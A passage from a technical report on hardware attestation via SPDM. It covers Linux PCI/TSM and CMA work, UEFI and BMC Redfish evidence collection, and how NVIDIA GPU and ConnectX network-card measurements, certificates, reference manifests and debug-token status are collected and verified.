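### The part that Linux did merge

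PCI/TSM is named after the TEE (trusted execution environment) Security Manager. On AMD servers this manager is firmware on a separate security processor, and on Intel and Arm servers it is software in a protected processor mode. The kernel asks the manager to set up an encrypted PCIe link to a device. The manager conducts the SPDM exchange because a confidential virtual machine will later need to verify that the device is genuine, and it trusts the manager but not the host. Williams's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* includes an implementation for AMD only.

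The merged code includes a status file called "authenticated", which is easy to misread. For a device under PCI/TSM, it shows whether the manager has connected to the device. The file contains no measurement, and a remote party cannot check it.

The merge message for the code describes the new link encryption as authenticating devices through certificates, while Poirier lists PCI/TSM as having no support for device authentication yet. Both are probably right, but about different recipients of the evidence. AMD's security processor can examine the device, but the host has no means of attesting it, as Williams acknowledged in a February 2026 message quoted in Wunner (2026), in *Re: [RFC v3 00/27] lib*. The plan for the framework in Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* puts certificates and measurements in the last of four phases, and AMD's patches were then at the second.

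The framework accepts only devices that support link encryption or TDISP, the PCIe protocol for assigning devices to confidential virtual machines, so a card with CMA alone does not qualify. Francis wrote a workaround and then described it as getting "hackier". Francis (2026), in *Re: [PATCH 08/18] PCI/TSM*, was still asking Williams for a better idea on 17 June.

### Should the kernel decide?

The delay is partly due to disagreement about which software should evaluate the evidence. In Wunner's design, the administrator loads trusted root certificates into the kernel, which checks each device against them at start-up and after every reset.

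Jason Gunthorpe, a kernel developer at NVIDIA, objected that this makes the kernel a second, weaker verifier. A remote service might approve a particular card on particular firmware. After a reset, the kernel could then accept a card that has a valid certificate but that the remote service would have rejected. Gunthorpe (2026), in *Re: [RFC v3 00/27] lib* argued that such a mistake would destroy the whole security model. Gunthorpe wanted the kernel to store what the verifier approved and, after a reset, check only that the device is still the same. Wunner replied that finding a different device after waking is normal on machines where people can swap cards.

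Williams (2026), in *Re: [RFC v3 00/27] lib*, largely sided with Gunthorpe. In this view, the "authenticated" file should mean only that certificates and measurements are available, and a program outside the kernel should decide what to do about them. If the program finds a problem on an ordinary host, it can only refuse to attach a driver. Francis's May version moved in this direction by removing the check against the kernel's list of roots. That seems the better design for remote attestation, since the kernel on a single server seldom sets the policy for a cluster.

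Williams also pointed out a limit of CMA that applies whichever verifier is used. The SPDM exchange authenticates the firmware that responds through the mailbox, but the driver controls the card through separate memory-mapped registers, and CMA does not ensure that those registers belong to the same device. TDISP closes this gap by locking the interface before the virtual machine accepts it. Williams still considered plain CMA better than nothing against less sophisticated attackers.

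The two parts of Linux that use SPDM can also interfere with each other. Wunner's code starts a new exchange after a device reset, and Poirier warned that this breaks the exchange PCI/TSM relies on. A server owner should therefore decide which software runs SPDM over a given channel.

### Platform firmware during boot

UEFI firmware can use the same mailbox before the operating system starts and record the result in PCR[2] of the host's TPM, as the Trusted Computing Group recommends. A remote verifier then gets the card's measurements as part of the host's boot record, which many operators already collect.

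The available code has been slow to support this. TianoCore's experimental modules run as applications in the UEFI shell, a command line that firmware with secure boot normally disables. In 2024, Francis submitted separate code to add DOE to EDK II, but the maintainers declined it because only SPDM would have used it. De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues combined the two pieces of code into a working system, and report both obstacles in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026).

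Their system is an emulated computer in QEMU, with a graphics processor and a network card among its devices. It boots as follows:

1. The emulator hashes the firmware image and stops if the hash or its signature is wrong.
2. While the firmware searches the PCIe and USB buses, it runs an SPDM exchange with each device it finds. The devices authenticate the firmware in return.
3. The firmware extends a TPM register with the SPDM messages that contain the certificates, the challenge and the measurements.
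4. If a device fails, the firmware leaves it uninitialised and continues with the others.

In one test, the researchers tampered with the expected certificate. Every device failed, including the drive that held the operating system, so the computer could not boot. All the emulated devices shared one certificate, so the test did not show whether the firmware could distinguish between two cards of the same make.

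SPDM slowed booting modestly. Across 10,000 boots with SPDM and 10,000 without, it raised the average from 10.2 to 11.5 billion instructions and from 12.4 to 13.4 billion processor cycles. The extra billion cycles take about 0.3 seconds at the test processor's top speed of 3.2 gigahertz. Cycle counts varied by 3 to 4 billion from boot to boot, so nobody would notice the increase on a single boot, but averages over this many boots are precise enough to show that it is real. Timings may differ on SPDM hardware, which de Freitas and colleagues believed was not yet on sale and planned to build themselves.

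A boot record has limits that faster hardware would not change. The remote verifier takes no part in the boot, so the firmware chooses the nonce. The verifier therefore has to trust the firmware to ensure that the card's report is fresh, although the TPM does record which firmware that was. In the emulated system, the firmware could no longer extend the register after a certain point in the boot, so the USB search had to be moved ahead of that point. GPU firmware loaded by the driver comes too late to be included in the record. Once Linux is running, it can also initialise a device that was rejected during boot.

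### The BMC and a Redfish request

A baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps working when the host is off. It sends SPDM messages to the cards over the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which can run on management wiring such as SMBus. These messages don't pass through the host's kernel, so an attacker who controls only the operating system can't alter the cards' responses on their way to the BMC.

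Administrators usually reach a BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. Redfish's ComponentIntegrity collection lists the components that can provide evidence. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents the procedure for BlueField, a network card with Arm processors and its own BMC.

The client first asks for the collection and receives two entries. One is the root of trust inside the BlueField chip, which holds measurements of the Arm and network components. The other is an external root of trust, which holds measurements of the card's BMC. The client then downloads the certificate chain for the entry it wants and sends a request for signed measurements, with three fields:

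| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SlotId | 0 | The certificate slot. NVIDIA supports only slot 0, which holds its own chain |
| MeasurementIndices | 2 and 5 | The measurements to return. Without this field, the BMC requests all of them |
| Nonce | d42a0594… | 32 random bytes from the client, as 64 hexadecimal digits |

The BMC responds to a request for measurements with a task number, and the client polls the task until its state is "Completed". A further request then fetches the signed measurements in Base64, the SPDM version (1.1.0 in the sample) and the names of the hash and signature algorithms. The BMC also records every such request in its event log, so the owner can see that someone asked.

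SPDM has no single request for only measurements 2 and 5, so the BMC presumably fetches measurement 2 unsigned and then measurement 5 with a signature that covers both. If so, the nonce appears only in the second request, and a verifier that looks for it at a fixed position near the start of the evidence will not find it.

This channel meets both conditions for remote checking, since the client supplies the nonce and receives the signed data. A malicious BMC could withhold a report or fetch it from another card, but could not pass off an old report as new. NVIDIA instructs clients to supply a nonce every time, but its sample request for all measurements contains none, so a client that copied it would have no proof that the report was fresh. All of NVIDIA's sample commands also use curl's -k option, which skips the check of the BMC's certificate. An impostor on the management network could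 then collect the BMC's root password, though it still could not forge a measurement.

The hash function also needs checking on real hardware, because a verifier that uses the wrong one will reject a genuine signature. The sample response gives SHA-512, while NVIDIA's list for its network devices has only SHA-384. The sample may come from the external root of trust, or the text may be inaccurate.

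The sample address in the same document refers to the component HGX_IRoT_NIC_0. HGX is NVIDIA's name for its multi-GPU boards, so the BMC of a large GPU server probably accepts the same request for its network cards.

On HPE servers, the management controller, iLO, can use SPDM to check PCIe cards and directly attached drives, according to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*. The feature is off by default because HPE does not expect every component to support SPDM. When an administrator turns it on, a card without SPDM changes the server's overall security status to "Risk", as a counterfeit would. A stricter setting halts the boot if a device fails the check.

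HPE's interface has the same action for signed measurements as NVIDIA's, and it rejects a nonce of the wrong length. But in HPE's sample output for a storage controller, the "SignedMeasurements" value is just the controller's four hashes joined together. Four 48-byte SHA-384 hashes fill all 192 bytes of the value, leaving no room for the 96-byte signature that the named algorithm would produce. The value is also identical in two samples, one with a nonce and one without, whereas a real signature over the nonce would differ. The samples may be placeholder text. If iLO really returns this, a remote client has to trust iLO's report about the card. An operator can check what iLO returns by sending two requests with different nonces and comparing the replies.

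### A vendor library on the host

A manufacturer can also build SPDM into its own driver instead of relying on the operating system's general support. De Freitas and colleagues list NVIDIA's open-source GPU driver among the existing SPDM implementations. A library such as NVIDIA's Corelib collects the evidence on the host, so a GPU owner does not have to wait for Linux to merge CMA. However, this approach requires a separate collector for each vendor, whereas CMA would allow a single program to work with every card.

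A library can collect evidence after the driver has loaded the GPU's remaining firmware, and can do so again during a job. But it runs in the part of the server that an attacker is most likely to control, and anyone with administrator rights can replace it with one that prints "valid" for every GPU. The operator should therefore use the library only to carry messages, and have another machine choose the nonce and check the signature.

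## What does a GPU report when confidential computing is off?

Corelib is NVIDIA's library for carrying SPDM messages to and from GPUs with CC mode off. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library, it finds the NVIDIA GPUs in a server, exchanges messages with their firmware, and returns signed measurements with each GPU's certificates. Corelib only collects this evidence. Checking it is a separate step that can happen on another machine.

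### Collecting evidence with Corelib

Corelib needs a Blackwell GPU, root access to the server, and version 1.1.0 or later of NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, a toolkit for collecting and checking evidence. NVIDIA released version 1.1.0 in February 2026. Corelib runs on ordinary Linux with x86 or Arm processors and doesn't need a confidential virtual machine.

The SDK includes a command-line tool, nvattest. The following command collects evidence from the server's GPUs:

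```
sudo nvattest collect-evidence --format=json --gpu-architecture=blackwell --gpu-evidence-source=corelib --nonce=$NONCE
```

| Part of the command | Effect |
|---|---|
| sudo | Gives the tool root privileges, which Corelib needs to reach the GPUs |
| collect-evidence | Fetches evidence without checking it |
| --format=json | Prints the result in a form that other programs can read |
| --gpu-architecture=blackwell | Names the GPU generation, which Corelib requires |
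| --gpu-evidence-source=corelib | Selects Corelib instead of the default source |
| --nonce=$NONCE | Supplies the verifier's 32 random bytes as 64 hexadecimal digits |

The tool accepts the command without a nonce, but NVIDIA recommends always providing one in production.

The default source is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a general library for querying GPUs through the driver. It is unclear how well NVML works for attestation with CC mode off. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to nvattest lists NVML for use in CC mode and Corelib for use outside it. But NVIDIA's *User Guide* to the SDK recommends NVML for "CC mode and general use", and an NVIDIA overview gives both libraries as options when CC mode is off. Corelib is the safer choice on Blackwell, since all three documents support it for this purpose.

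The output has one entry per GPU, with the first four fields below, and two fields for the whole collection:

| Field | Content | Does the GPU's signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| arch | The GPU generation, such as BLACKWELL | No |
| nonce | A copy of the nonce | No, but it covers the nonce inside the evidence |
| evidence | The SPDM request and response, in Base64 | Yes |
| certificate | The certificate chain, in Base64 | No, but each certificate has its own signature |
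| result_code | 0 if the collection succeeded | No |
| result_message | A description of the result, such as "Ok" | No |

A result code of 0 means only that the tool obtained the evidence. A GPU with unacceptable firmware could produce the same code, so 0 does not indicate a pass.

### What the H100's report contains

Gu and colleagues describe the H100's report in detail, based on what they pieced together from patents, presentations, NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and their own experiments. They ran the experiments in confidential virtual machines, so CC mode was on.

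The H100's report contains 64 measurement records. Each consists of a format field, a size field and a hash of the component it covers, which can be firmware or a configuration. The hashes are probably 48 bytes long. That is the length in output from another H100 posted by lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*. Each measurement block would then take 55 bytes:

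64 × 55 = 3,520 bytes

The request, the signature and the response's fixed fields add 175 bytes, for a total of 3,695. Even with the largest free-form field that SPDM 1.1 allows, eight such GPUs would produce about 38 kilobytes of evidence, excluding certificates. An operator could easily store daily reports from a large cluster.

The H100 uses the free-form field for what Gu and colleagues call an opaque block. This block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions so that the verifier can select the matching reference values.

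The certificate chain has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The driver | The model certificate |
| Model | The driver | The provisioner certificate |
| Provisioner | The driver | The device identity certificate |
| Device identity | The GPU | The attestation certificate |
| Attestation | The GPU | The report |

The GPU stores the private key for its device identity certificate in fuses on the chip. In a 2023 white paper, NVIDIA states that it destroys all other copies during manufacturing. At each full chip reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. It uses the identity key only to certify the attestation key.

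Code in the GSP's read-only memory starts this process. The GPU authenticates the first piece of changeable GSP firmware and measures certain security fuses, then derives the attestation key from the measurements. As in DICE, the key stays the same after every reset as long as the measured values don't change.

Sources differ on which of the GPU's small processors assembles the report. Gu and colleagues found patents that assign the job to SEC2, a security processor, and an NVIDIA presentation that assigns it to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). They note that the difference doesn't affect the user. According to a reply in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, when an H100 starts up, a separate root-of-trust chip, if the board has one, first authenticates and loads the FSP's firmware. The chain then continues to the GSP and SEC2. The reply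 also describes the measurement store as registers that code can extend, as in the host's TPM.

### What changes when the mode is off

The overall format of the evidence probably stays the same. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* has a sample from a Hopper GPU, collected through NVML before the tool supported Corelib. It begins with the same four characters as the Corelib sample from a Blackwell GPU, which means both start with an SPDM 1.1 request for signed measurements. Someone may have copied one sample from the other, so comparing two real reports would be stronger evidence. NVIDIA says Corelib collects firmware measurements, a certificate chain, and architecture and version information, which also fits Gu and colleagues' description.

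Some of the signed values should change when CC mode is off, because one purpose of the report in CC mode is to let a tenant confirm that the mode's protections are on. The reference values then have to allow for both settings, or a healthy GPU with the mode off would fail attestation. An operator could find which values change by comparing reports from the same GPU and firmware in each mode.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a newer format for verification results for confidential virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. Its ear_nvidia_purpose field distinguishes infrastructure attestation, which reaches the GPU through a management channel, from attestation for particular CC modes. A party that is about to send secrets to a GPU could therefore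 reject a result obtained for routine fleet checks. The draft doesn't specify a purpose for evidence that the host collects with CC mode off, such as the evidence Corelib collects.

In CC mode, a GPU can't run jobs until the user or the software that manages the server sets it to "Ready", normally after a successful attestation. With CC mode off, the GPU accepts jobs whether or not anyone has checked it, so the operator has to build a rule into the scheduler to keep jobs off a GPU that fails attestation.

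### How a verifier checks the report

The nvattest tool can check evidence saved in a file, so the server with the GPU only has to collect the evidence. Whoever runs the check has to supply the nonce separately, and should take it from the verifier's own record, not the file.

Gu and colleagues and NVIDIA's white paper describe the checks for the H100 in CC mode:

1. The verifier replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false root. It then checks the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
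2. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
3. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it chose.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the opaque block. For each, it downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file of reference values, and checks the file's signature and certificates.
5. It combines the values from both RIMs into one list and compares the GPU's measurements with it. A single mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

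NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists further checks. One compares the firmware identifier (FWID) in the certificate with the report because, as with DICE, a valid chain alone doesn't rule out altered code. Another confirms that the two RIMs don't both have an active value at the same index, because the verifier would otherwise have two competing values for one measurement.

A driver RIM has a name such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.54.14, where GH100 is the chip in the H100 and 550.54.14 is the driver version. If NVIDIA has no RIM for the version in the report, the check fails. Since the report determines which RIMs apply, a GPU with old firmware can match the RIMs for that firmware.

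An operator can run these checks on its own machine or send the evidence to NVIDIA's online verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Local checks still require RIMs and revocation status from NVIDIA. An operator on an isolated network can keep local copies of both, but the revocation information may then be out of date, according to NVIDIA's white paper.

According to the white paper, NRAS stores each nonce with a hash of the device's public key for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same pair. Each NRAS server keeps this record in its own memory, so a repeated request might succeed if it reaches a different server. A relying party should therefore still check that the result contains the nonce it chose.

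NRAS also applies its own policy before it issues a result. NVIDIA's white paper explains that this is because some measurements may not match for a known reason, and the verifier may still accept the GPU. An operator who wants an exact match should check the measurement result as well as the overall result.

### The claims in the result

The verifier returns its findings as claims, which are named statements about the GPU. They come in signed tokens that follow an internet standard, the Entity Attestation Token. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation interfaces explains that one token gives the overall result and a separate token for each device gives the details. A token from a local verifier on the GPU's own server is only as trustworthy as that server.

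These are the main claims, with the values from lripoll96's H100:

| Claim | What it states | Value |
|---|---|---|
| measres | Whether the measurements match the RIMs | fail |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | null |
| dbgstat | Whether the GPU's debug facilities are on | null |
| hwmodel | The hardware model | GH100 A01 GSP BROM |
| ueid | An identifier for the GPU | Not in the post |

The hwmodel value probably comes from the device identity certificate, because that certificate belongs to the GSP's boot ROM (BROM). The ueid claim helps a verifier count GPUs. A dishonest host could send eight requests to the same healthy GPU, so a verifier that receives eight good reports from a server should check that they contain eight different ueid values.

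This H100 was in a virtual machine on Google Cloud, with CC mode on. It failed attestation after a reboot on 19 February 2026, passed after a fresh start on 1 March, and failed again after an automatic reboot the next day. Its signature, nonce, certificates and versions were all valid. Only the measurement at index 9 differed from its reference value, and it had the same wrong value in both failures. lripoll96 found that further reboots didn't help, but stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again fixed the problem. Random corruption is unlikely because the wrong values were identical, and the fix suggests that some state survived an ordinary reboot.

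A GPU with a null dbgstat would fail NVIDIA's example policy for nvattest, which requires secure boot to be on and dbgstat to be "disabled". According to lripoll96, an earlier discussion described the two null values as a known issue at NVIDIA. The post shows detailed claims only from a failed check, so it's unclear whether a successful check on the same GPU would have filled in those values.

Policies can also break when the format of the claims changes. A successful measres value was "comparison-successful" in one early version and is "success" in the current one. The certificate claims have changed from a single true or false to a group of fields with expiry dates and revocation reasons. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates the NRAS interface that introduced the current version to April 2025. In the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a GPU passed the local verifier's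 measurement check, but the user's policy rejected the result over one claim about conflicts between the RIMs. The policy and the verifier may have used different versions of the claims. After each SDK update, an operator should test a policy against known good GPUs before letting the policy remove servers from a cluster.

### "Driver" measurements are measurements of firmware

Despite its name, the "driver RIM" file covers driver-loaded firmware and does not contain a hash of the NVIDIA driver on the host. A developer asked about this on NVIDIA's forum after attestation still passed with a modified kernel driver loaded. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and its driver-loaded firmware. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

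| Code | Where it runs | Covered by the GPU's report? |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | The GPU | Yes, through the VBIOS RIM |
| Driver-loaded firmware | The GPU | Yes, through the driver RIM |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | The host's processor | No |

NVIDIA's white paper describes attestation more broadly, as a check of the GPU "and its associated driver, firmware, and microcode". The forum reply is more precise and matches the developer's test, so it is probably more reliable.

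The driver version among the claims has the same limit. On lripoll96's H100 it was 580.126.09. A match with the RIM for that version would show that the GPU is running that release's firmware, but not that the release's kernel driver is unmodified. In CC mode, a tenant can check the driver by measuring the whole virtual machine with the host processor's help. With CC mode off, the operator needs some other check on the host's software, such as measured boot.

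The distinction may also affect when to collect evidence. NVIDIA doesn't list the GPU driver among Corelib's requirements and says the library communicates directly with the firmware, so it may work before the driver has loaded. A report collected then couldn't include the firmware that the driver loads, so an operator who wants complete evidence should collect it after the driver has started.

### What NVIDIA does not publish

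lripoll96 asked what index 9 measures. NVIDIA doesn't publish what each measurement index means for its GPUs. The RIM files use generic names such as Measurement_1, and the mismatch record from lripoll96's H100 describes the source only as "Firmware". An operator can detect that a value has changed but can't tell from the index whether the cause was, say, the GSP's firmware or a setting.

NVIDIA publishes such tables for other parts. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what each index means on NVIDIA's network cards. *eRoT Measurements* does the same for external root-of-trust chips, but warns that the indices may change with firmware updates and that verifiers should rely on the reference values for each release. GPU indices might change in the same way, which would be a reason not to build a verifier around fixed positions, but NVIDIA could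 still publish a table for each release.

Without the table, an operator can't independently confirm claims such as secboot and dbgstat from the measurements, and has to trust NVIDIA's verifier to derive them correctly. Outsiders also have no official way to calculate the expected hashes from the firmware files. The developer on NVIDIA's forum asked for one, but the reply didn't address that part of the question.

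Attestation failures are also hard to investigate. NVIDIA describes a case in which repairs to certain Hopper GPUs caused attestation to fail. When a GPU has a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA can permanently disable the channel by programming fuses instead of replacing the GPU. This changes the GPU's measurements, and driver versions before 550.127.05 didn't recognise the new values as legitimate. The GPUs worked normally, but attestation reported a measurement mismatch, as it might after an attack, until the driver was updated. Without NVIDIA's advisory, an operator would have had little chance of connecting the mismatch to a memory repair.

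The draft by Kostal and colleagues would make results somewhat easier to interpret. Its sample result for a Blackwell chip names groups of measurements, including the FSP, the hardware configuration, the fuses and the firmware microcodes. It has separate lists for groups that match the reference values, groups that conflict with them, and groups that have none.

The sample lists the fuses and the firmware microcodes as having no reference values, yet it gives the GPU's overall status as "affirming", the positive result. The sample gives the hardware model as GH100, a Hopper chip, but its measurement names refer to Blackwell, so it isn't output from a real GPU. It still suggests that a GPU could receive a positive result when the verifier has no reference values for its firmware. An operator who uses this format should require the firmware groups to be on the matching list rather than rely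 on the overall status.

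## What does a network card report?

NVIDIA publishes a table explaining each measurement index for its network cards, but not for its GPUs. A verifier can therefore tell whether a changed value comes from the card's firmware, its configuration or a debugging feature. The fullest table is for the ConnectX-9, the successor to the ConnectX-8 cards in the DGX B300.

### The ConnectX-9 list

Version 1.3.0 of the list in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has 51 entries, 20 of which are in use. The last column of the table below shows which entries have a reference value in the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), the file of reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware release.

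| Index | What it records | Form | In the CoRIM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The version of this list | 4 raw bytes | Yes |
| 2 | PSC firmware | 64-byte hash | Yes |
| 3, 4 | The equipment maker's configuration of the platform and network firmware | 64-byte hashes | Yes |
| 5, 6 | NVIDIA's configuration of the same firmware | 64-byte hashes | Yes |
| 7, 8 | Platform and network firmware versions | 9 and 3 raw bytes | Yes |
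| 9, 10 | Platform and network security versions | 3 and 1 raw bytes | Yes |
| 11 | Network firmware | 64-byte hash | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | 64-byte hash | No |
| 13 | Hardware configuration of this particular card | 64-byte hash | No |
| 14 | Debug token status | 4 raw bytes | Yes, as all zeros |
| 15, 16 | DICE firmware identifiers | 48 raw bytes each | Yes |
| 17 | PCI device identity | 9 raw bytes | Yes |
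| 18 | Minimum security versions | 3 raw bytes | No |
| 19–49 | Nothing (reserved) | 1 byte each, always FF | No |
| 50 | Debug token configuration | 92 raw bytes | No |
| 51 | Device identity in the format of a firmware update protocol | Varies | Yes |

Index 11 covers the firmware that does the card's main job. Index 2 covers firmware for the PSC, which NVIDIA does not spell out. The PSC has its own bootloader and minimum security version, so it is probably the card's security processor.

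The four configuration hashes cover the equipment maker's settings and NVIDIA's settings separately. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the hashes also cover options that an administrator can change later. They probably don't, because one published value has to match every card with the same model and firmware.

Indices 9 and 10 give the current security versions, and index 18 gives the lowest security versions that the card should still accept for the network firmware, the PSC firmware and the PSC bootloader. Suppose the network firmware has security version 5 and the minimum is 3. The card is up to date, but someone with access to the host could probably still install firmware with security version 3 or 4. A verifier that checks only the current version would miss this.

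Indices 17 and 51 identify the card's model rather than the individual card. Index 17 holds the same vendor, device and subsystem numbers that the host reads from the card's configuration space.

The firmware and configuration hashes use SHA-512, which may be why NVIDIA's sample response from a BlueField card lists SHA-512. The SHA-384 in NVIDIA's list of algorithms may apply only to signatures.

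A signed report of all measurements, excluding index 51 and any free-form data, is about 1.3 kilobytes, or a third the size of the H100's. The 31 reserved entries take up 248 bytes of that, but NVIDIA notes that cards leave them out under SPDM 1.2 and later.

### Why index 1 comes first

The meaning of an index can change from one version of the list to the next. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* has three versions, which differ at these two positions:

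| Version | Index 14 | Index 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | Reserved, with all bits set to 1 | Device identity for firmware updates |
| 1.2.0 | Debug token status | Reserved |
| 1.3.0 | Debug token status | Minimum security versions |

A verifier that applied the newest definitions to a card with version 1.1.0 would interpret the 32 ones at index 14 to mean that every debug token is in use. It should therefore read the version at index 1 first. For version 1.3.0, the four bytes at index 1 are 00 03 00 01, with the major version in the last byte and the minor version in the middle two.

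### What the reference file contains

A CoRIM is a compact binary file that can be signed. It contains one or more smaller manifests, called CoMIDs, each with the reference values for a device or part of one. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, the company's online service provides CoRIMs for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. The ConnectX files also come with the firmware releases.

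NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, written for external root-of-trust chips, explains the gaps in the ConnectX-9 file: the file leaves out values specific to one device, as well as deprecated and unused entries. Index 13 differs between cards by definition, index 50 contains the card's own identifier, and the minimum security version at index 18 probably depends on which updates a card has received. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* states that the file covers only measurements that affect the device's security, but this can't fully explain the gaps, since a minimum security version affects security too.

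NVIDIA includes the hardware configuration hash (index 12) in the file for the ConnectX-8 but not in the one for the ConnectX-9, and gives no reason.

NVIDIA tells verifiers of the external chips to ignore any measurement without a reference value. An operator can do better with a network card by saving the values at indexes 12 and 13 when the card arrives, investigating if they change, and choosing a minimum for index 18.

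IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a page on the Internet Engineering Task Force's wiki, shows what a real file looks like. Its example from April 2025 is for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082 and contains just five reference values: the version of the list and four firmware hashes. The manifest's name begins with 15b3102115b3003300, which is the card's PCI identity:

| Digits | Meaning |
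|---|---|
| 15b3 | Vendor |
| 1021 | Device model |
| 15b3 | Vendor of the board |
| 0033 | Board model |
| 00 | A byte that NVIDIA defines |

The wiki page also lists several obstacles for general-purpose verifiers. The file followed an older draft of the format, so a standard tool could read it only after the user removed two outer labels. The reference values named NVIDIA as the vendor but didn't name the product, so a program had to infer it from the file's name. The certificate for checking the file's signature had to be downloaded separately, from a link deep inside the file.

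The numbering also differs between sources. In this file, index 1 is the four-byte version of the list, but NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* assigns the card's index 1 to a 64-byte hash of its fuses and board settings. If both are accurate, a verifier that matches entries only by number would reject a healthy card.

### A healthy report and one with a debug token

A debug token is a signed file that unlocks functions NVIDIA normally blocks, so that engineers can diagnose a fault. Suppose a verifier has a complete report from a ConnectX-9 and has already checked the signature, nonce and certificate chain. It could then proceed as follows:

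1. It reads the version of the list from index 1.
2. It reads the device identity from index 17 and the firmware versions from 7 and 8, and finds the matching CoRIM.
3. It compares every value that the CoRIM contains.
4. It compares indices 15 and 16 with the firmware hashes in the card's certificates.
5. It applies the operator's own rules, such as a minimum security version, and compares 12 and 13 with the saved values.

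On a healthy card, all of these checks succeed, and the block for index 14 consists of these bytes:

0E 01 07 00 83 04 00 00 00 00 00

The first byte is the index, since 0E is 14 in hexadecimal. The next six give the format, the sizes and the value type, and the last four are the value. With a customer support token in use, the block becomes

0E 01 07 00 83 04 00 03 00 00 00

Two bits in the value describe each type of token. The lower bit is 1 if someone has applied such a token since the last reset, and the upper bit is 1 if the token is in use now. The first byte of the value can therefore look like this:

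| Byte | Binary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000000 | No token since the last reset |
| 01 | 000001 | A customer support token since the last reset, but not in use now |
| 03 | 000011 | A customer support token in use |
| 0C | 001100 | A debug firmware token in use |
| 30 | 110000 | An FRC token in use (NVIDIA doesn't spell out FRC) |

The CoRIM contains only zeros for index 14, so any of the last four rows fails the comparison. A customer support token unlocks functions in the normal firmware, so every firmware hash may still match, and a verifier that checked only the hashes would accept the card. With a debug firmware token, the card can run different firmware, which should also change index 11 and the identifier at index 16.

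A reset presumably clears the record of a token that is no longer in use. An operator who collects reports only after start-up could therefore miss a token that someone applied and removed between two resets.

The older ConnectX-7 might not report tokens. Version 1.2.0 of NVIDIA's list for that card assigns index 7 to token status, but NVIDIA describes this version as meant for future firmware.

### What a token unlocks

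NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* describes how to make a token. A tool on the host creates a file for a specific card, a dedicated server signs it, and the operator applies the signed token to that card. For a debug firmware token, the operator also supplies the debug firmware.

Some tokens are responses to a challenge from the card. Index 50 appears to hold this challenge, because it includes a 32-byte nonce, the card's unique identifier and the identifier of a key pair. With these, the signing server could make a token that works on only one card. A verifier must not confuse this nonce with the separate one in the SPDM request.

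An older edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* lists what its diagnostic tools can do on a card with secure firmware, with and without a customer support token. These are some of the functions:

| Function | Without a token | With a token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the card's control registers | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the control registers | No | Yes |
| Dump received packets | No | Yes |
| Dump the rules for handling packets | No | Yes |
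| Dump the queues of pending transfers, which includes reading host memory | No | Yes |
| Change the state of a connection | No | Yes |
| Write directly to the firmware's flash memory | No | No |

The token thus gives someone on the host much of the firmware's access to traffic, but no direct way to replace the firmware in flash. Newer cards may differ in the details.

Under NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements*, an operator who has used a debug token on a GB200 server must remove the token and then reset the stored data of the management controllers and the main processors to factory settings. NVIDIA evidently thinks debug access can leave changes that remain after the token is removed. The procedure has no step for the network cards, so a clean value at index 14 after a reset may be the best evidence available for them.

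### Seven certificates on a ConnectX-7

The ConnectX-7 keeps NVIDIA's certificate chain in slot 0. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* numbers the certificates from L1, nearest the root, to L7:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | Firmware hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L3 | The firmware image | None |
| L4 | NVIDIA's production process, which stores it in write-protected memory | None |
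| L5 | The card, at each boot | The hardware configuration and the first changeable code |
| L6 | The card, at each boot | Runtime firmware |
| L7 | The card, at each boot | Runtime firmware |

The card signs the measurements with the private key that matches L7. It holds L5, L6 and L7 in volatile internal memory and recreates them at the next boot.

The first firmware hash appears in L5, so L4 should stay the same through firmware updates, which makes it the better certificate to record in an inventory. If an operator recorded L7 instead, the card would look like a new one after every update.

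NVIDIA supplies a CoRIM with the hashes from these certificates only on request. The public file on the IETF's wiki page doesn't contain those hashes, so a verifier with only that file can check the firmware hashes in the measurements but has no reference values for L5 to L7. That weakens the protection against altered firmware that reports the original hashes.

NVIDIA followed an early draft, so the ConnectX-7 also stores its hashes under a certificate field number that the Trusted Computing Group reserves for a different structure. A program written for the current registry could fail to read the hashes.

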